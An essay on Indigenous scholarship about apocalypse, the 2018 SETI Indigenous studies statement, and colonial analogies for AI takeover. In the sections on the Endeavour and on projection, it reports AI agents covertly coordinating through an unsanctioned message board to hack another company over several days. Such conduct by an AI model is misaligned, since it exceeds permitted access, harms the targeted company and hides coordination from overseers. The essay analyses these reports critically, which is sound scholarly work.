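Whyte is wary of what he calls narratives of finality, in which Indigenous peoples have been declining for centuries and the present crisis is about to destroy them. He finds such narratives even among sympathetic scholars, some of whom treat Indigenous peoples as the last holders of an ancient wisdom that could save everybody else. In his view, this lets sympathisers cast themselves as rescuers and overlook how thoroughly colonialism has already changed the people they hope to rescue.

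### Ancestors and descendants in conversation

In Whyte's article, imagining what ancestors would think is both a figure of speech and a method. He starts from the Anishinaabe word *aanikoobijigan*, which means both ancestor and descendant. The word suggests to him a sense of time as a spiral, in which people live alongside relatives who have died and relatives not yet born. Time still moves forward, but the living are in a continuing conversation with both groups, and each person goes from being a descendant to being an ancestor over a lifetime.

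Whyte describes a practice he calls "counterfactual dialogue". People ask how a particular generation of ancestors would interpret a present problem, what a future generation would want done about it, and what each would advise. They answer without full information, and what they judge right or wrong depends partly on their answers.

Whyte imagines how ancestors who lived when the United States was young would see the present. He thinks they would be struck less by the lost species and the ceremonies that people no longer perform in the old way than by the disempowerment of women in Native communities, the lack of consent and trust between peoples, and how little weight people give to animals and plants. He thinks future generations would likewise care less about whether a tradition reached them unaltered than about having trusting relationships, a spiritual life and political leaders who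 act with their consent.

An obvious worry is that the living will attribute their own opinions to their ancestors. The ancestors in Whyte's dialogue do sound much like a twenty-first-century scholar of environmental justice. He partly anticipates this objection, writing that the exercise does not require historical accuracy and that the ancestors had many flaws. He claims only that if the seasonal round had ever worked at its best, it could not have excluded women from leadership. Read this way, the dialogue is a way to work out what a community values rather than evidence about the eighteenth century.

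Considering what later generations might want can still change a decision. Whyte suggests that the Menominee could easily have thought only of future income when they negotiated with the United States in the nineteenth century. But their descendants also inherited a forest they use for ceremonies and family gatherings, and young Menominee people he has met talk about it in spiritual terms. Whyte infers that the negotiators may have considered what their descendants would want besides money, though he cites no record of their reasoning.

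### After the apocalypse

Whyte is one of several scholars who describe colonisation as the end of a world. In a 2014 book, the Anishinaabe scholar Lawrence Gross argues that Native Americans saw their respective worlds end, which scholars of religion call an apocalypse, and that "Indians survived the apocalypse." He says the result is post-apocalyptic stress syndrome, a condition resembling post-traumatic stress that affects a whole society, its institutions as well as its individual members. In his account, the aftermath is long and painful, and many Native Americans are still living through it.

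The Anishinaabe literary scholar Grace Dillon finds the same idea in fiction. Dillon wrote in the introduction to a 2012 anthology of Indigenous science fiction that Native people are living in a "post-Native Apocalypse". The stories are about what people do in that world, and Dillon later distinguished their theme of flourishing from "mere survival". Cutcha Risling Baldy, who is Hupa, Yurok and Karuk, uses the zombie series *The Walking Dead* to help students understand what California's Native peoples went through. The series suits this purpose because it is mostly about how survivors treat one another after the old order has gone.

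In *On the Importance of a Date, or Decolonizing the Anthropocene* (2017), Heather Davis, a white settler-Canadian, and Zoe Todd, who is Métis, compare colonialism to a seismic shockwave that has rolled around the world for five centuries, destroying languages, legal orders and ways of life. They see the dread of climate change in Europe and North America as that shockwave reaching the nations that set it off.

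Davis and Todd wanted geologists to date the Anthropocene from 1610, following a proposal by the geographers Simon Lewis and Mark Maslin. Ice cores show that atmospheric carbon dioxide dipped by 7 to 10 parts per million, reaching its low point in about that year. Lewis and Maslin attribute much of the dip to the deaths of Indigenous Americans, because forest grew back over their abandoned fields and absorbed carbon. They put the population of the Americas at 54 to 61 million in 1492 and 6 million by 1650. That decline of 48 to 55 million is consistent with the figure of 50 million deaths that Davis and Todd use.

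The figure is very uncertain. Estimates of the population of the Americas in 1492 range from about 8 million to more than 100 million, and researchers dispute how much of the dip in carbon dioxide the regrowth explains. In 2024 geologists voted against recognising the Anthropocene as a formal epoch. But if Lewis and Maslin are even roughly right, the population fell by about 90% within 160 years, and "apocalypse" is a reasonable word for that.

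Davis and Todd also concede a limit to the comparison. They write that the present is truly terrifying because the scale of destruction has grown exponentially and governments often obstruct people's efforts to adapt, not because powerful people now face what Indigenous and Black people have faced for centuries. The past they describe is therefore a precedent for the kind of harm that climate change may do, but possibly a poor guide to its size.

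### Crisis as a reason to skip consent

In *Against Crisis Epistemology*, published two years after the dystopia article, Whyte (2020) argues that colonisers have often defended their actions as responses to an emergency. People who think this way assume that the crisis is unprecedented, so the past has few usable lessons, and that it is urgent, so any harm done in responding quickly is regrettable but acceptable. Whyte says both assumptions are easy to abuse, even for people who swear they have the best intentions.

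Whyte's clearest example of urgency is Celilo Falls, a major Native fishery on the Columbia River. The United States flooded it in the 1950s by building the Dalles Dam, while politicians were calling for more power and irrigation to meet the Soviet threat. A senator thanked "our Indian friends" for their "great donation" to the project, though they had no power to refuse and some were losing the only way of life they had known.

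Whyte finds the same pattern in projects meant to protect the climate. In the 1990s, a Dutch foundation and the Uganda Wildlife Authority planted eucalyptus trees at Mount Elgon to offset emissions from power companies in the Netherlands. Whyte quotes the Indigenous advocates Victoria Tauli-Corpuz and Aqqaluk Lynge, who report that the wildlife authority violently drove out the Benet people after the area became a national park in 1993, and that rangers killed more than 50 people in 2004. In British Columbia, the Site C dam promised so much low-carbon electricity that some First Nations had to shelve their own renewable energy projects.

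The assumption that a crisis is unprecedented does less obvious harm, because people who think a problem is new have no reason to consult those who have faced it before. American journalists and officials have described the relocation of Native villages threatened by coastal erosion as the first of its kind. But the United States has been relocating Native communities since at least the nineteenth century, and those communities learned a lot about how such moves go wrong.

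These cases show that people have repeatedly misused claims of urgency. Like Miller's precedents, they don't show how often this happens, because Whyte chose them for the harm they involved. It is also hard to tell how much the sense of crisis contributed. The United States had been taking Native land long before the Cold War became a new reason to do so, and it might have built some of the dams anyway.

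Whyte calls his alternative an epistemology of coordination. It means understanding a situation through the relationships among those involved, especially whether they treat one another with care, reciprocity and respect for consent. He accepts that some crises are real, including those colonialism inflicted, and that trust takes a long time to build and may not come soon enough to prevent ecological damage. That last admission is uncomfortable because Indigenous peoples are among those a late response to climate change would hurt most.

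The difficulty is smaller where the relationships already exist. Whyte cites Susan Lobo's research on "urban clan mothers", women whose homes became gathering places for Native people in American cities. Federal policy had moved many families there in the mid-twentieth century. The women offered newcomers food, a bed, advice and a link to their home communities, and could do it quickly because people trusted them. Consent takes longest to obtain when a government first seeks it during an emergency.

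### From climate change to AI

Whyte remarks in the 2020 essay that its points may apply to crises other than climate change, without naming AI. In Vox's *Native American histories show rebuilding is possible — and necessary — after catastrophe*, B.L. Blanchard, a lawyer, novelist and enrolled member of the Sault Ste. Marie Tribe of Chippewa Indians, lists AI with climate change and nuclear war among the apocalypses that people now fear. She writes that Native people's world ended long ago and then kept ending, and that they know from experience that there is a future afterwards. She pictures history as a wheel that turns from creation to destruction to re-creation, and complains that prophets of doom stop at destruction.

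Blanchard's family history offers some support for the claim. Under an 1887 law that broke up communal Native land, the government told her family in Michigan that they could stay if they gave up farming in common and accepted separate 160-acre plots. White settlers could buy whatever was left over. The family accepted. Two cousins of her great-grandmother went to a boarding school where staff forcibly sterilised them, and her father did not learn the Anishinaabe language until he was in his sixties. Yet her relatives still fish the same lakes and hunt in the same woods.

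This history shows that a people can lose its institutions, its land and most of its control over its own life, and still have members who go on to make something new. The loss is a catastrophe even so, and neither Whyte nor Gross thinks that survival made colonisation tolerable. If AI systems kept every person fed and healthy but made all the important decisions themselves, humanity would have lost what Whyte says the Anishinaabe lost. A plan for AI that aimed only to keep people alive would not prevent this.

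This history is not a precedent for human extinction. Gross, Whyte and Blanchard all reason from the fact that their peoples survived, but extinction would leave nobody to rebuild, suffer from post-apocalyptic stress or write a novel about it. In Whyte's idea of time, the living can talk with their descendants, and one word, *aanikoobijigan*, means both ancestor and descendant. A last generation would have no descendants to talk with and would be nobody's ancestors.

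A people that has lost most of its self-rule may recover some of it, as the Menominee did, if it has a court or a Congress to appeal to. Extinction is permanent, so the two losses differ as the sturgeon's decline differs from the passenger pigeon's extinction. Death tolls alone can obscure this difference. If humanity lost nine-tenths of its members, the proportion that Lewis and Maslin's figures imply for the Americas, it would be the worst disaster in recorded history. Blanchard's wheel could still turn afterward, because some 800 million people would remain, roughly as many as were alive in the mid-eighteenth century.

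Survivors' testimony is also necessarily incomplete. Blanchard acknowledges that colonisation destroyed entire nations, cultures and languages. A nation with no living descendants did not survive its apocalypse and has no scholars to write about it, so the evidence that peoples survive apocalypses comes only from those that did.

Blanchard might accept much of this. She expects humans to disappear one day, and finds some comfort in how small they are in the history of the universe. But then the promise that something new will always follow destruction is about the Earth, and it offers little to a reader who is worried about people. A writer in The Nation, reporting on "postapocalyptic Indigenous people like me", suggests more modestly that those who have lost a world and lived might have something to offer humanity as it faces disease and climate change, which seems right for disasters that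 people survive.

Whyte's warning about urgency carries over to AI more easily, because it is about how people behave in anything they believe is a crisis. The closest parallel to the Dalles Dam is the argument that a country must build powerful AI before a rival does, and that this takes priority over land, water and local objections. Many people who argue that AI might escape human control instead want developers to slow down, which would leave more time to ask for consent. But they could still override people, for example by setting up global controls that a few governments design and everyone else has to obey.

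Writers who compare AI to European colonisers imply that the crisis has a precedent, and so recall the kind of history that Whyte thinks crisis talk suppresses by assuming a crisis is unprecedented. But most of them, Smith included, use the precedent only to show how badly things could go, and do not ask what colonised peoples learned about bargaining, resisting or rebuilding.

### Disagreements about hope and apocalypse

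Not every Indigenous writer wants to offer lessons to the rest of humanity. Indigenous Action's "anti-futurist" manifesto, *Rethinking the Apocalypse* (2020), was published anonymously, but the Social Science Research Council's citation library attributes it to Klee Benally, a Diné activist. Benally shares much with Whyte. He writes that many worlds have ended before this one, that time is not a line, and that the living exist together with their ancestors and with generations not yet born. He also thinks that stories about the end of the world belong to a colonial culture that always needs an enemy to destroy.

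Benally and Whyte disagree about how to respond. Whyte criticises would-be allies to make better alliances possible, and has advised the federal government on climate policy. Benally wants nothing from governments, whether treaties, recognition or action on global warming, and writes that "our world lives when their world ceases to exist." In an addendum set in an imagined future, attacks on power supplies, transport and communications have ended colonial rule. Many Indigenous people depend on those systems too, and the manifesto doesn't explain how they would manage without them. It does show that warnings about the end of the world are ambiguous, since someone may hope for an end to the colonial order without wanting people to die. An AI that killed everyone would destroy Benally's world as well as the colonisers'.

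Other Indigenous activists do speak of a crisis, so Whyte's suspicion of crisis talk is one Indigenous position among several. A manifesto by the network Futuros Indígenas, republished by Resilience, describes the future as a territory to defend in a time of climate crisis.

A different objection is that the whole approach is too hopeful. Chipato and Chandler (2023), in *After the end of the world*, discuss Todd and a range of Black, Indigenous and Latin American thinkers, though not Whyte. They worry that if the world has already ended, all that remains is to adapt to living in the ruins, which then starts to look natural. Scholars praise oppressed people for their resilience and search their ways of life for a better future, while the oppression continues. Chipato and Chandler contrast this with Marx, who wanted to abolish the conditions that produced working-class life under capitalism,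 not celebrate that life. They would likewise put ending the present world, which they regard as built on hostility to Black people, ahead of imagining a new one.

The objection is weaker against Whyte than against Blanchard, who writes that what people rebuild is neither better nor worse than what they lost, only different. Whyte calls the present a dystopia, which hardly makes it seem natural, and like Chipato and Chandler he criticizes scholars who treat Indigenous peoples as a resource for saving humanity. But Chipato and Chandler do identify a way people could misuse his argument in discussions of AI. Someone who wanted the public to accept rule by machines could point out that other peoples have lost control of their future and carried on.

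The political theorist Joe Davidson thinks the critics of apocalyptic talk have gone too far. Davidson's *The Apocalypse from Below* (2024) counts Whyte among those who accuse climate prophets of presenting the fears of particular groups as everybody's. Davidson takes such criticisms seriously, and agrees that visions of the end can make people fatalistic or excuse authoritarian measures. But Davidson argues that apocalyptic movements, like wars, can be just despite their dangers, and proposes to judge them by their causes, their conduct and the society they hope to bring about. European colonisers who believed that a new world required the genocide of Indigenous people fail the last of these tests.

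Davidson is mainly concerned with causes, and especially with who is speaking. Davidson argues that when oppressed people say the world is ending, or ought to, they may come to see their situation more clearly and discover possibilities that the existing order had hidden, but that powerful people who say it gain neither benefit. This argument is compatible with much of what Whyte and Gross do, since they use the language of apocalypse to explain the position of a colonised people.

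The test is harder to apply to AI. A warning from the head of an AI company comes from above, and by Davidson's standard deserves suspicion. The same warning from people who have no say in what the company builds might count as coming from below, even if some of them are wealthy by the world's standards. But Davidson is asking whether apocalyptic talk is politically defensible, not whether the prediction is correct. The head of the company may have self-interested reasons to warn that AI could take over and may also be right.

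## The Indigenous studies statement to scientists searching for alien intelligence

Whyte and Davidson were writing about the climate. The closest thing to a direct reply to the colonial comparison comes from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), in which astronomers look for signs of technology beyond Earth. Many of them have used the European arrival in the Americas as a guide to what contact might be like. In 2018, one SETI group asked four Indigenous studies scholars for advice, and the scholars said the astronomers had drawn the wrong lessons from that history.

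The physicist Stephen Hawking made the best-known version of the comparison. He said in a television documentary that a visit from aliens would go much as Columbus's landing did, "which didn't turn out well for the Native Americans" (Heussner, 2010, *Stephen Hawking*). He cited human behaviour as evidence, saying "We only have to look at ourselves."

In 2014 Hawking and three other scientists compared the arrival of AI to that of aliens in *Stephen Hawking*, published in The Independent. If a superior alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, people would hardly reply that they would leave the lights on, yet this was more or less how the world was treating AI. In *Intelligent Machines*, the astrophysicist Mario Livio (2015) discussed fears of aliens and of AI together. He observed that, if taken seriously, these fears could mean that people should neither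 look for advanced aliens nor try to build superior machines.

### Columbus and the astronomers

NASA launched its first search for alien signals on 12 October 1992, the 500th anniversary of Columbus's landing. In *Imaginative Cosmos* (2021), the historian of science Rebecca Charbonneau quotes a promotional booklet that likened listening for voices in space to sailing the high seas without knowing what peoples were waiting. She also describes an earlier episode in which a US senator mocked the project as a waste of public money, and the astronomer Frank Drake responded that there was no evidence of the New World when Columbus left Spain.

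Some people objected at the time. At the launch ceremony, the astronomer Carl Sagan said that Columbus had hardly discovered a place where hundreds of thousands of people already lived. Lewis and Maslin estimate that at least 54 million people lived in the Americas. On the same day, Apache protesters gathered at the University of Arizona, which was helping to build an observatory, with a telescope to be called Columbus, on a mountain sacred to the Apache.

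### The 2018 workshop

NASA stopped funding such searches in the early 1990s, and private donors took over. The best funded of the new projects, Breakthrough Listen, began in 2015 with $100 million from the billionaire Yuri Milner, and Hawking helped to guide it. In May 2018 the SETI centre at Berkeley held a workshop for the project with five working groups from different disciplines, including one for Indigenous studies.

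*An Introduction to Settler Science and the Ethics of Contact* (Shorter and TallBear, 2021) identifies two of the group's four members as Indigenous. Sonya Atalay, an archaeologist, is Anishinaabe. Kim TallBear, who studies the relationship between science and Indigenous peoples, is enrolled in the Sisseton-Wahpeton Oyate, a Dakota nation. The introduction identifies the other two, David Delgado Shorter and William Lempert, as settlers. The statement consists of a joint text followed by individual comments from Atalay, Lempert and Shorter, so some of its most quotable arguments are the work of settler scholars who have spent years working with Indigenous communities.

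The organisers asked what the group most wanted SETI scientists to know about possible contact. The group's four members wrote thirteen pages, though the organisers asked for no more than three. Atalay, Lempert and colleagues (2021) published the text unedited three years later as *Indigenous Studies Working Group Statement*. They did not claim to speak for their field, and said that four other scholars in it would have written something different.

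By the presenters' own account, the scientists received them badly. Three of the four presented by video. Shorter and TallBear write that people in the room rolled their eyes, talked among themselves or looked at their phones, and that Shorter had to ask some men to stop talking over Atalay. The video link then failed in one direction. The three remote presenters thought they had been cut off and began to talk privately, while people in the room in Berkeley could still see and hear them. Lempert, who was there in person, asked the others to cut or mute the feed, but they left it on because the conversation was relevant to the workshop.

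This is one side's account, though several people who had been present emailed the group to apologise, which supports it. Undark's *Decolonizing the Search for Extraterrestrial Life* reports that neither Breakthrough Listen nor the Berkeley centre responded to repeated requests for comment. Lempert is kinder than his colleagues, giving the organisers credit for including Indigenous studies at all and considering SETI one of the space projects most concerned with ethics. Jason Wright, who directs a SETI centre at Penn State, told Undark that few people in his field know anything about Indigenous perspectives and that they should take the group's work to heart.

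### Ranking civilisations

Breakthrough Listen described itself as a search for transmissions from "advanced civilizations", and its researchers' draft for the workshop treated a sign of technology as a sign of an intelligent civilisation. The four scholars objected to both ideas. "Cultures are not either intelligent or not," they wrote. Measures of intelligence are designed for individuals, and the scholars regard applying them to a whole people as a form of racism. Measuring a society's intelligence would also require deciding what counts, such as its languages, arts or economy, and outsiders have long misjudged all of these. The scholars trace the assumption that advanced peoples meet less advanced ones to settler colonial violence in the Americas and elsewhere.

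In the early 1960s the Soviet SETI researcher Nikolai Kardashev proposed a scale that ranks civilisations by the power they can use. A Type I civilisation is close to the present level on Earth, Type II uses all the energy of its star, and Type III uses the energy of a whole galaxy. Sagan later gave Earth a score of 0.7. The scale is a sensible guide to what a telescope might detect, because more power allows a stronger signal. Charbonneau objects that it also assumes every society develops along the same path. A society that had learned to live well without endless growth would get a low score and might never show up in a search.

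The astronomer Michael Hart relied on a similar assumption in 1975. He reasoned that humans have colonised every part of the globe they could, so if alien civilisations existed, at least one would have colonised the galaxy by now. Since none has come here, he concluded that there are probably none. As Charbonneau points out, this treats the conduct of some human societies as a law of nature. Hart later became involved with a white supremacist organisation and described himself as a white separatist. This suggests that talk of ranking civilisations is closer to earthly politics than it looks, though it does not refute his astronomy.

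The group's objection is a strong one against conquest stories that treat Cortés's victory as a smarter species meeting a less smart one. Calling the Spaniards "more advanced" is little better, since it means judging a whole people by a few Spanish advantages, such as ships and steel.

The statement's objection is much weaker against claims about AI. When researchers report that a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, they are describing how one system performs on one kind of task, and others can check the result. They don't have to rank cultures or agree on a definition of intelligence, which some Indigenous writers on AI define much more broadly than computer scientists do. Even readers who reject the word "intelligence" would still have to decide how to respond to the model's ability to exploit software.

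The four scholars also argue that being excellent at one thing, such as long-range signalling, "does not mean advancement in anything else." This is a useful warning about AI, because a system that outperforms specialists at programming may have poor judgement about when to stop. Such narrow ability is not very reassuring, though, because the conquistadors' advantages were narrow too.

### Good intentions and the *Endeavour*

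Atalay's own comment begins "Intent ≠ impact". She writes that well-meaning Europeans who gave too little thought to the effects of their actions could do disastrous harm to the peoples they met. In *From Interstellar Imperialism to Celestial Wayfinding*, Lempert (2021) gives the example of James Cook's first voyage, which involved astronomers.

In 1768 the Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific body, persuaded the king to pay for an expedition to Tahiti, where Cook and an astronomer were to time the passage of Venus across the face of the Sun. Astronomers used such measurements to calculate the distance to the Sun, eventually to within 1% of the modern figure. Cook worried about spreading European diseases, and the society's president had told him not to claim land. But Cook also carried sealed orders, to be opened after the work in Tahiti, to search for a southern continent that Britain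 might annex. He sailed on to New Zealand and Australia, where settlers later dispossessed the Indigenous peoples.

Lempert uses the voyage to show that idealistic plans can end in disaster when an empire pays for them, which is slightly different from Atalay's point. The harm in Australia came from a separate aim that the government funding the voyage kept secret, not from any carelessness by the astronomers in measuring Venus.

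Both problems can arise with AI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (August 2026) reported OpenAI's finding that its training may have inadvertently reinforced behaviour that contributed to a break-in by its agents. This is Atalay's problem, because the developers may have trained their system to do something they didn't want. The *Endeavour*'s problem would arise if researchers built a system carefully and their investors or government then used it for purposes the researchers had never agreed to. Lempert predicts something similar in SETI. If astronomers confirmed a signal, he expects that state agencies would take over and the astronomers would have little say in what followed.

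People who worry about AI takeover already accept that developers' good intentions are not enough. The example of the *Endeavour*, which sailed with sealed orders, gives them a reason to ask who is paying for the work as well, because a perfectly obedient AI could still serve its funders' undisclosed aims.

### When contact begins

Shorter suggests thinking of first contact as a phase, whereas popular accounts tend to give it a date, such as the day Columbus landed or the day a signal arrives. He writes that peoples on various continents watched and listened to one another, and tried to understand what they saw, before they met. By this reasoning, astronomers who are planning a search and deciding what to listen for have already begun making contact, and the ethical questions already need answers.

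SETI scientists often answer that they are only listening. A radio telescope that sends nothing can't infect anyone, and Lempert concedes that physical contact with aliens is highly improbable in the near term. He replies that it is hard to believe nobody on Earth would ever answer a signal, so those who search for one share responsibility for what follows. This seems right, although it stretches the meaning of "contact" considerably. The group's description of the search as "immoral", at least until its leaders explained their intentions, also sounds harsh, since the possible victims may not exist and would probably be many light years away.

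The idea of contact as a phase suits AI better than it suits astronomy. People are already living with AI systems, and developers are deciding now what to train them on and what to let them do. If AI disempowered people gradually, there might be no single date like 12 October 1492, and anyone waiting for one could miss the period when their choices still mattered.

Shorter also demands that SETI show it is doing no harm, instead of offering a theory that it might not. This is trivially easy for a telescope that only receives signals, but impossible if the proof must cover every later consequence. It is a serious request for a company about to release an AI system. The company can test the system first, and under Shorter's rule it would have to produce the evidence, instead of leaving the public to prove a danger.

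### The right to refuse contact

The group's most radical proposal is that life "in all forms" has a right to refuse contact. Those who seek contact would have to protect others from disease, outside influence and social disruption. Lempert links the idea to Audra Simpson, a Kahnawà:ke Mohawk anthropologist who describes Mohawks refusing American and Canadian citizenship because they regard themselves as citizens of their own nation.

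Isolated peoples on Earth offer an example of how beings could refuse contact before anyone has asked them, and how others can respect that refusal by staying away. Since 1987 Brazil's official policy has been to leave these peoples alone unless their survival is at risk, on the assumption that people who avoid outsiders have chosen to do so. The policy has often failed because loggers and miners ignore it, but it shows that a government can recognize a right to refuse contact.

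In the case of AI, the right to refuse would belong to everyone who has to live with it. People can choose not to use a chatbot, but they can't avoid living in a world where employers, armies and governments rely on such systems. The decision that matters is whether to build them, and most people have no part in it. People who compare AI to colonizers usually ask whether humans could resist a superior newcomer, but a right to refuse means first asking who agreed to invite it.

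Indigenous claims to consent usually belong to peoples, not individuals. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the group recommends to SETI as a model, requires states to consult Indigenous peoples through their own representative institutions and seek their free, prior and informed consent before adopting laws that may affect them. A comparable rule for AI would avoid giving each of eight billion people a veto, which would block every new technology, but it would need bodies that could speak for the public and refuse on its behalf. It would also have to specify what happens when one country refuses and its rival doesn't.

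SETI has in one respect gone further than the AI industry. Under the draft principles in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025), scientists would not answer a confirmed signal until they had finished consulting the United Nations and other international bodies. No company has to obtain the world's agreement before it trains a more capable AI. But the SETI rule is voluntary, and nobody has yet had a signal to answer. The rule might not last long if governments saw an advantage in replying first.

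### A written statement of ethics

The working group doubted that the scientists would listen, so it made only one formal recommendation, that SETI write a charter or statement of research ethics. The document should explain why contact matters to the scientists and their funders, and what they stand to gain. It should also accept that life may take unfamiliar forms, that there is no objective way to call one society more advanced than another, and that others may refuse contact. In 1989, astronomers had adopted principles for the period after a detection, but the group wanted guidance that applied while the scientists were still listening for signals.

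The astronomers have since revised those principles, and the International Academy of Astronautics (2026) has ratified a new version. Garrett and colleagues describe new language on ethics in the drafts, along with plans for a code of conduct. This is closer to what the working group asked for, though it is hardly a reply. The academy says more than 350 researchers and practitioners took part, but that appears to be the number it invited to comment. Thirty people responded to the main survey on the August 2025 draft. The invitations went to SETI researchers, a centre at the University of St Andrews that studies what should follow a detection, and about 25 experts in space law. None of the invited groups is an Indigenous organisation.

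Lempert's own history raises a doubt about the recommendation. He argues that rules against interference, like the "prime directive" in *Star Trek*, have mostly served to make colonial projects look virtuous. Cook's voyage supports this argument more strongly than Lempert says. The Royal Society's president advised Cook in writing that the inhabitants of any country he reached were its legal possessors, and that no European nation had a right to settle there without their voluntary consent. Even Cook's sealed orders told him to get the inhabitants' consent. In August 1770 he claimed the east coast of Australia for Britain without it.

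Another document probably would not have helped the people on that coast, who could not enforce the ones Cook already carried. A charter is still worth having because it gives critics a standard to hold an organisation to, but it works only if someone outside the organisation can enforce it. The same is true in AI, where companies have published many principles and mostly judge for themselves whether they have kept them.

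### Violent aliens as projection

Lempert's individual comment offers a psychological explanation for the fear of aliens. He writes that virtually all Western science fiction imagines violent colonial encounters in which either aliens kill us or we should kill them, and he calls this "a clear projection of a violent colonial disposition onto other beings." On this account, people descended from colonisers expect strangers to behave as their ancestors did.

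This argument has some merit. H. G. Wells opened *The War of the Worlds* (1898) by saying that European settlers had exterminated the Tasmanians, and asked whether his readers could complain if Martians made war in the same spirit. (Wells was wrong about the extermination, since Aboriginal Tasmanians survive today.) But Wells drew the comparison deliberately, to make British readers imagine themselves as the victims of an empire. The fear also appears outside the West. In Liu Cixin's Chinese trilogy *The Three-Body Problem*, which Lempert praises in a note, ruthless aliens act from mutual suspicion and a need to survive.

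The charge of projection is quite damaging to Hawking's argument. Hawking had no evidence about aliens and said openly that he was reasoning from human behaviour, so if Lempert is right that colonisers are a poor sample of intelligent life, little of Hawking's case remains. This doesn't show that aliens would be friendly, which would also be a guess, and a prediction can be correct even if people first believed it for bad reasons.

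People can observe AI, unlike alien intelligence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written after outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI, concerns an incident in which the company's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of another company that lasted several days. Neither this evidence nor the theoretical argument that power is useful for almost any goal depends on colonial history, although a critic might reply that an agent that treats everything around it as a resource looks rather like a coloniser.

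The incident gives people a reason to worry about controlling AI systems, but it does not show that the systems want to conquer anyone. OpenAI says its models were trying to complete the tests it had set them, and breaking rules to finish a task is very different from ruling a continent. Lempert could still say that predicting an empire of machines from such an incident draws on old stories.

With AI, however, people could both project the colonial disposition Lempert describes onto the machines and pass it on to them. Language models learn from human writing, which includes centuries of arguments for conquest and many stories about machines that rebel, and their behaviour may reflect some of this material.

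## The charge that writing on human extinction borrows colonial suffering

Stories in which aliens or machines conquer humanity often draw on real conquests. Several scholars object to this, and they make three distinct complaints. The first is that writers on extinction get colonial history wrong. The second is that these writers use this history without the consent of the people it happened to, and use those people's ideas without credit. The third is that fear of a future catastrophe draws attention away from Indigenous people who are alive now. Many of the scholars who make these complaints are not Indigenous.

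### The Tasmanians who were not extinct

The best-known case is Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898), in which Martians invade southern England. Their minds are as far above human minds as ours are above those of animals, and they want a warmer planet because Mars is growing too cold to live on. The narrator recalls the supposed extermination of the Tasmanians and doubts that humans are "such apostles of mercy as to complain". The novel already contains much of a modern essay on AI takeover, including a superior intelligence that has no sympathy for humans and wants what they have.

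The passage condemns the colonists, but it also calls the Tasmanians one of humanity's "inferior races" and mentions them straight after two animals, the "vanished" bison and the dodo. Of the three, only the dodo was extinct. Hundreds of bison survived in North America, and Aboriginal people still lived in Tasmania. One of them, Fanny Cochrane Smith, had received land and a pension from the colony's parliament. In 1899, the year after the novel came out as a book, she recorded Aboriginal songs on wax cylinders.

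Wells hardly exaggerated the violence. Several thousand Aboriginal people probably lived in Tasmania when the British settled there in 1803. War and disease killed most of them within about thirty years, and the colonial government then moved some 200 survivors to Flinders Island, where most of them died.

The belief that nobody remained comes largely from the death in 1876 of Truganini, a Nuenonne woman from Bruny Island, whom newspapers called the last Tasmanian. They ignored Smith, as well as the Bass Strait island families descended from Aboriginal women and the European sealers who had taken many of these women by force. Officials and scientists generally did not count people with European ancestors as Aboriginal, so they could declare Aboriginal Tasmanians extinct while their descendants still lived nearby.

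Aboriginal Tasmanians, many of whom call themselves palawa, have long said that they are still here. When the documentary *The Last Tasmanian* came out in 1978, the Aboriginal lawyer and activist Michael Mansell and others protested that it denied their existence, and with it their claim to land. A government that believes a people has died out sees nobody to return land to. Tasmania passed its first law returning land to Aboriginal people in 1995, nineteen years after the federal parliament passed one for the Northern Territory.

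Truganini herself also suffered because of the label. She had feared that scientists would take her body, and after her death the Royal Society of Tasmania dug it up. The museum in Hobart displayed her skeleton until 1947 as a relic of a vanished people. Aboriginal people scattered her ashes in the channel beside Bruny Island in 1976, as she had wished, and the museum and the society apologised in 2021. The label still complicates questions of identity. About 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander in the 2021 census, and Aboriginal organisations disagree about how many of these claims are sound. These disputes are harder to settle because officials refused for generations to record anyone as Aboriginal.

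The best defence of Wells is that he meant to condemn empire. He recalled in 1920 that the novel grew out of a remark his brother Frank made on a walk in Surrey, perhaps after they had been discussing how disastrous the Europeans' arrival had been for the Tasmanians. This clears Wells of indifference, but generations of readers still took from the novel a false belief, one which Aboriginal Tasmanians were trying to correct.

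Correcting the error barely weakens the comparison, because settlers still took all of Tasmania and most of its Aboriginal people died. The corrected example, of a people who lost nearly everything but survived, is closer to what Noah Smith and other writers on AI have in mind.

### Identifying with victims and as victims

Wells also gave his British readers an escape that no Tasmanian had. The Martians die of earthly diseases within weeks and the English get their country back, whereas in most real colonial encounters disease killed Indigenous people.

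In *Reverse Colonization* (2021), David Higgins, who studies science fiction, calls such stories reverse colonisation narratives because they ask people who have mostly benefited from empire to imagine being colonised. Palmer-Patel, in *Book Review* in the journal *Fafnir*, explains the distinction on which Higgins's argument depends. Readers may identify *with* victims of empire, and so better understand what an empire does to people, or they may identify *as* victims and come away with a grievance of their own. Higgins calls the second response "imperial masochism", in which people who benefit from empire play the part of its victims and gain power by doing so.

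Most of the book's examples come from the 1960s. In Frank Herbert's *Dune* and Robert Heinlein's *Stranger in a Strange Land*, Higgins finds elite male heroes struggling to free their colonised minds. He then traces this idea in present-day politics, where antifeminists online say they have taken the "red pill", the pill that reveals the hidden truth in the film *The Matrix*. Elliot Rodger, who murdered six people in 2014 and blamed women for rejecting him, left a manifesto that drew on popular science fiction. *Who Controls the Narrative?* (Attebery, 2021) adds that Higgins traces direct links from such writing to far-right militias and to land-grabbers such as the rancher Cliven Bundy. Bundy claimed an inherited right to graze cattle on federal land in Nevada, in a region that was Southern Paiute country before ranchers arrived.

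Higgins does not blame the novels for the violence and accepts that some reverse colonisation stories are thoughtful. Attebery praises Wells for a subtlety and self-doubt that later stories about Asian invaders lacked. Palmer-Patel complains that the authors Higgins chose are all white men, apart from Samuel Delany, and that the book does not mention this. The evidence is also skewed towards resentful readers, who leave manifestos and forum posts, while someone who read Wells and became more doubtful about the empire may have left no trace.

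The men in Higgins's examples direct their resentment at women, immigrants and minorities, who often have less power than they do. Writing on AI takeover makes a machine the coloniser, so a reader can fear it without resenting any group of people. More basically, calling someone's sense of victimhood a fantasy requires knowing that the person is not a victim. If AI could take control from everyone, then readers who see themselves as potential victims are right. Higgins's theory can explain why the role of victim appeals to comfortable people, but it can't establish whether the danger is real.

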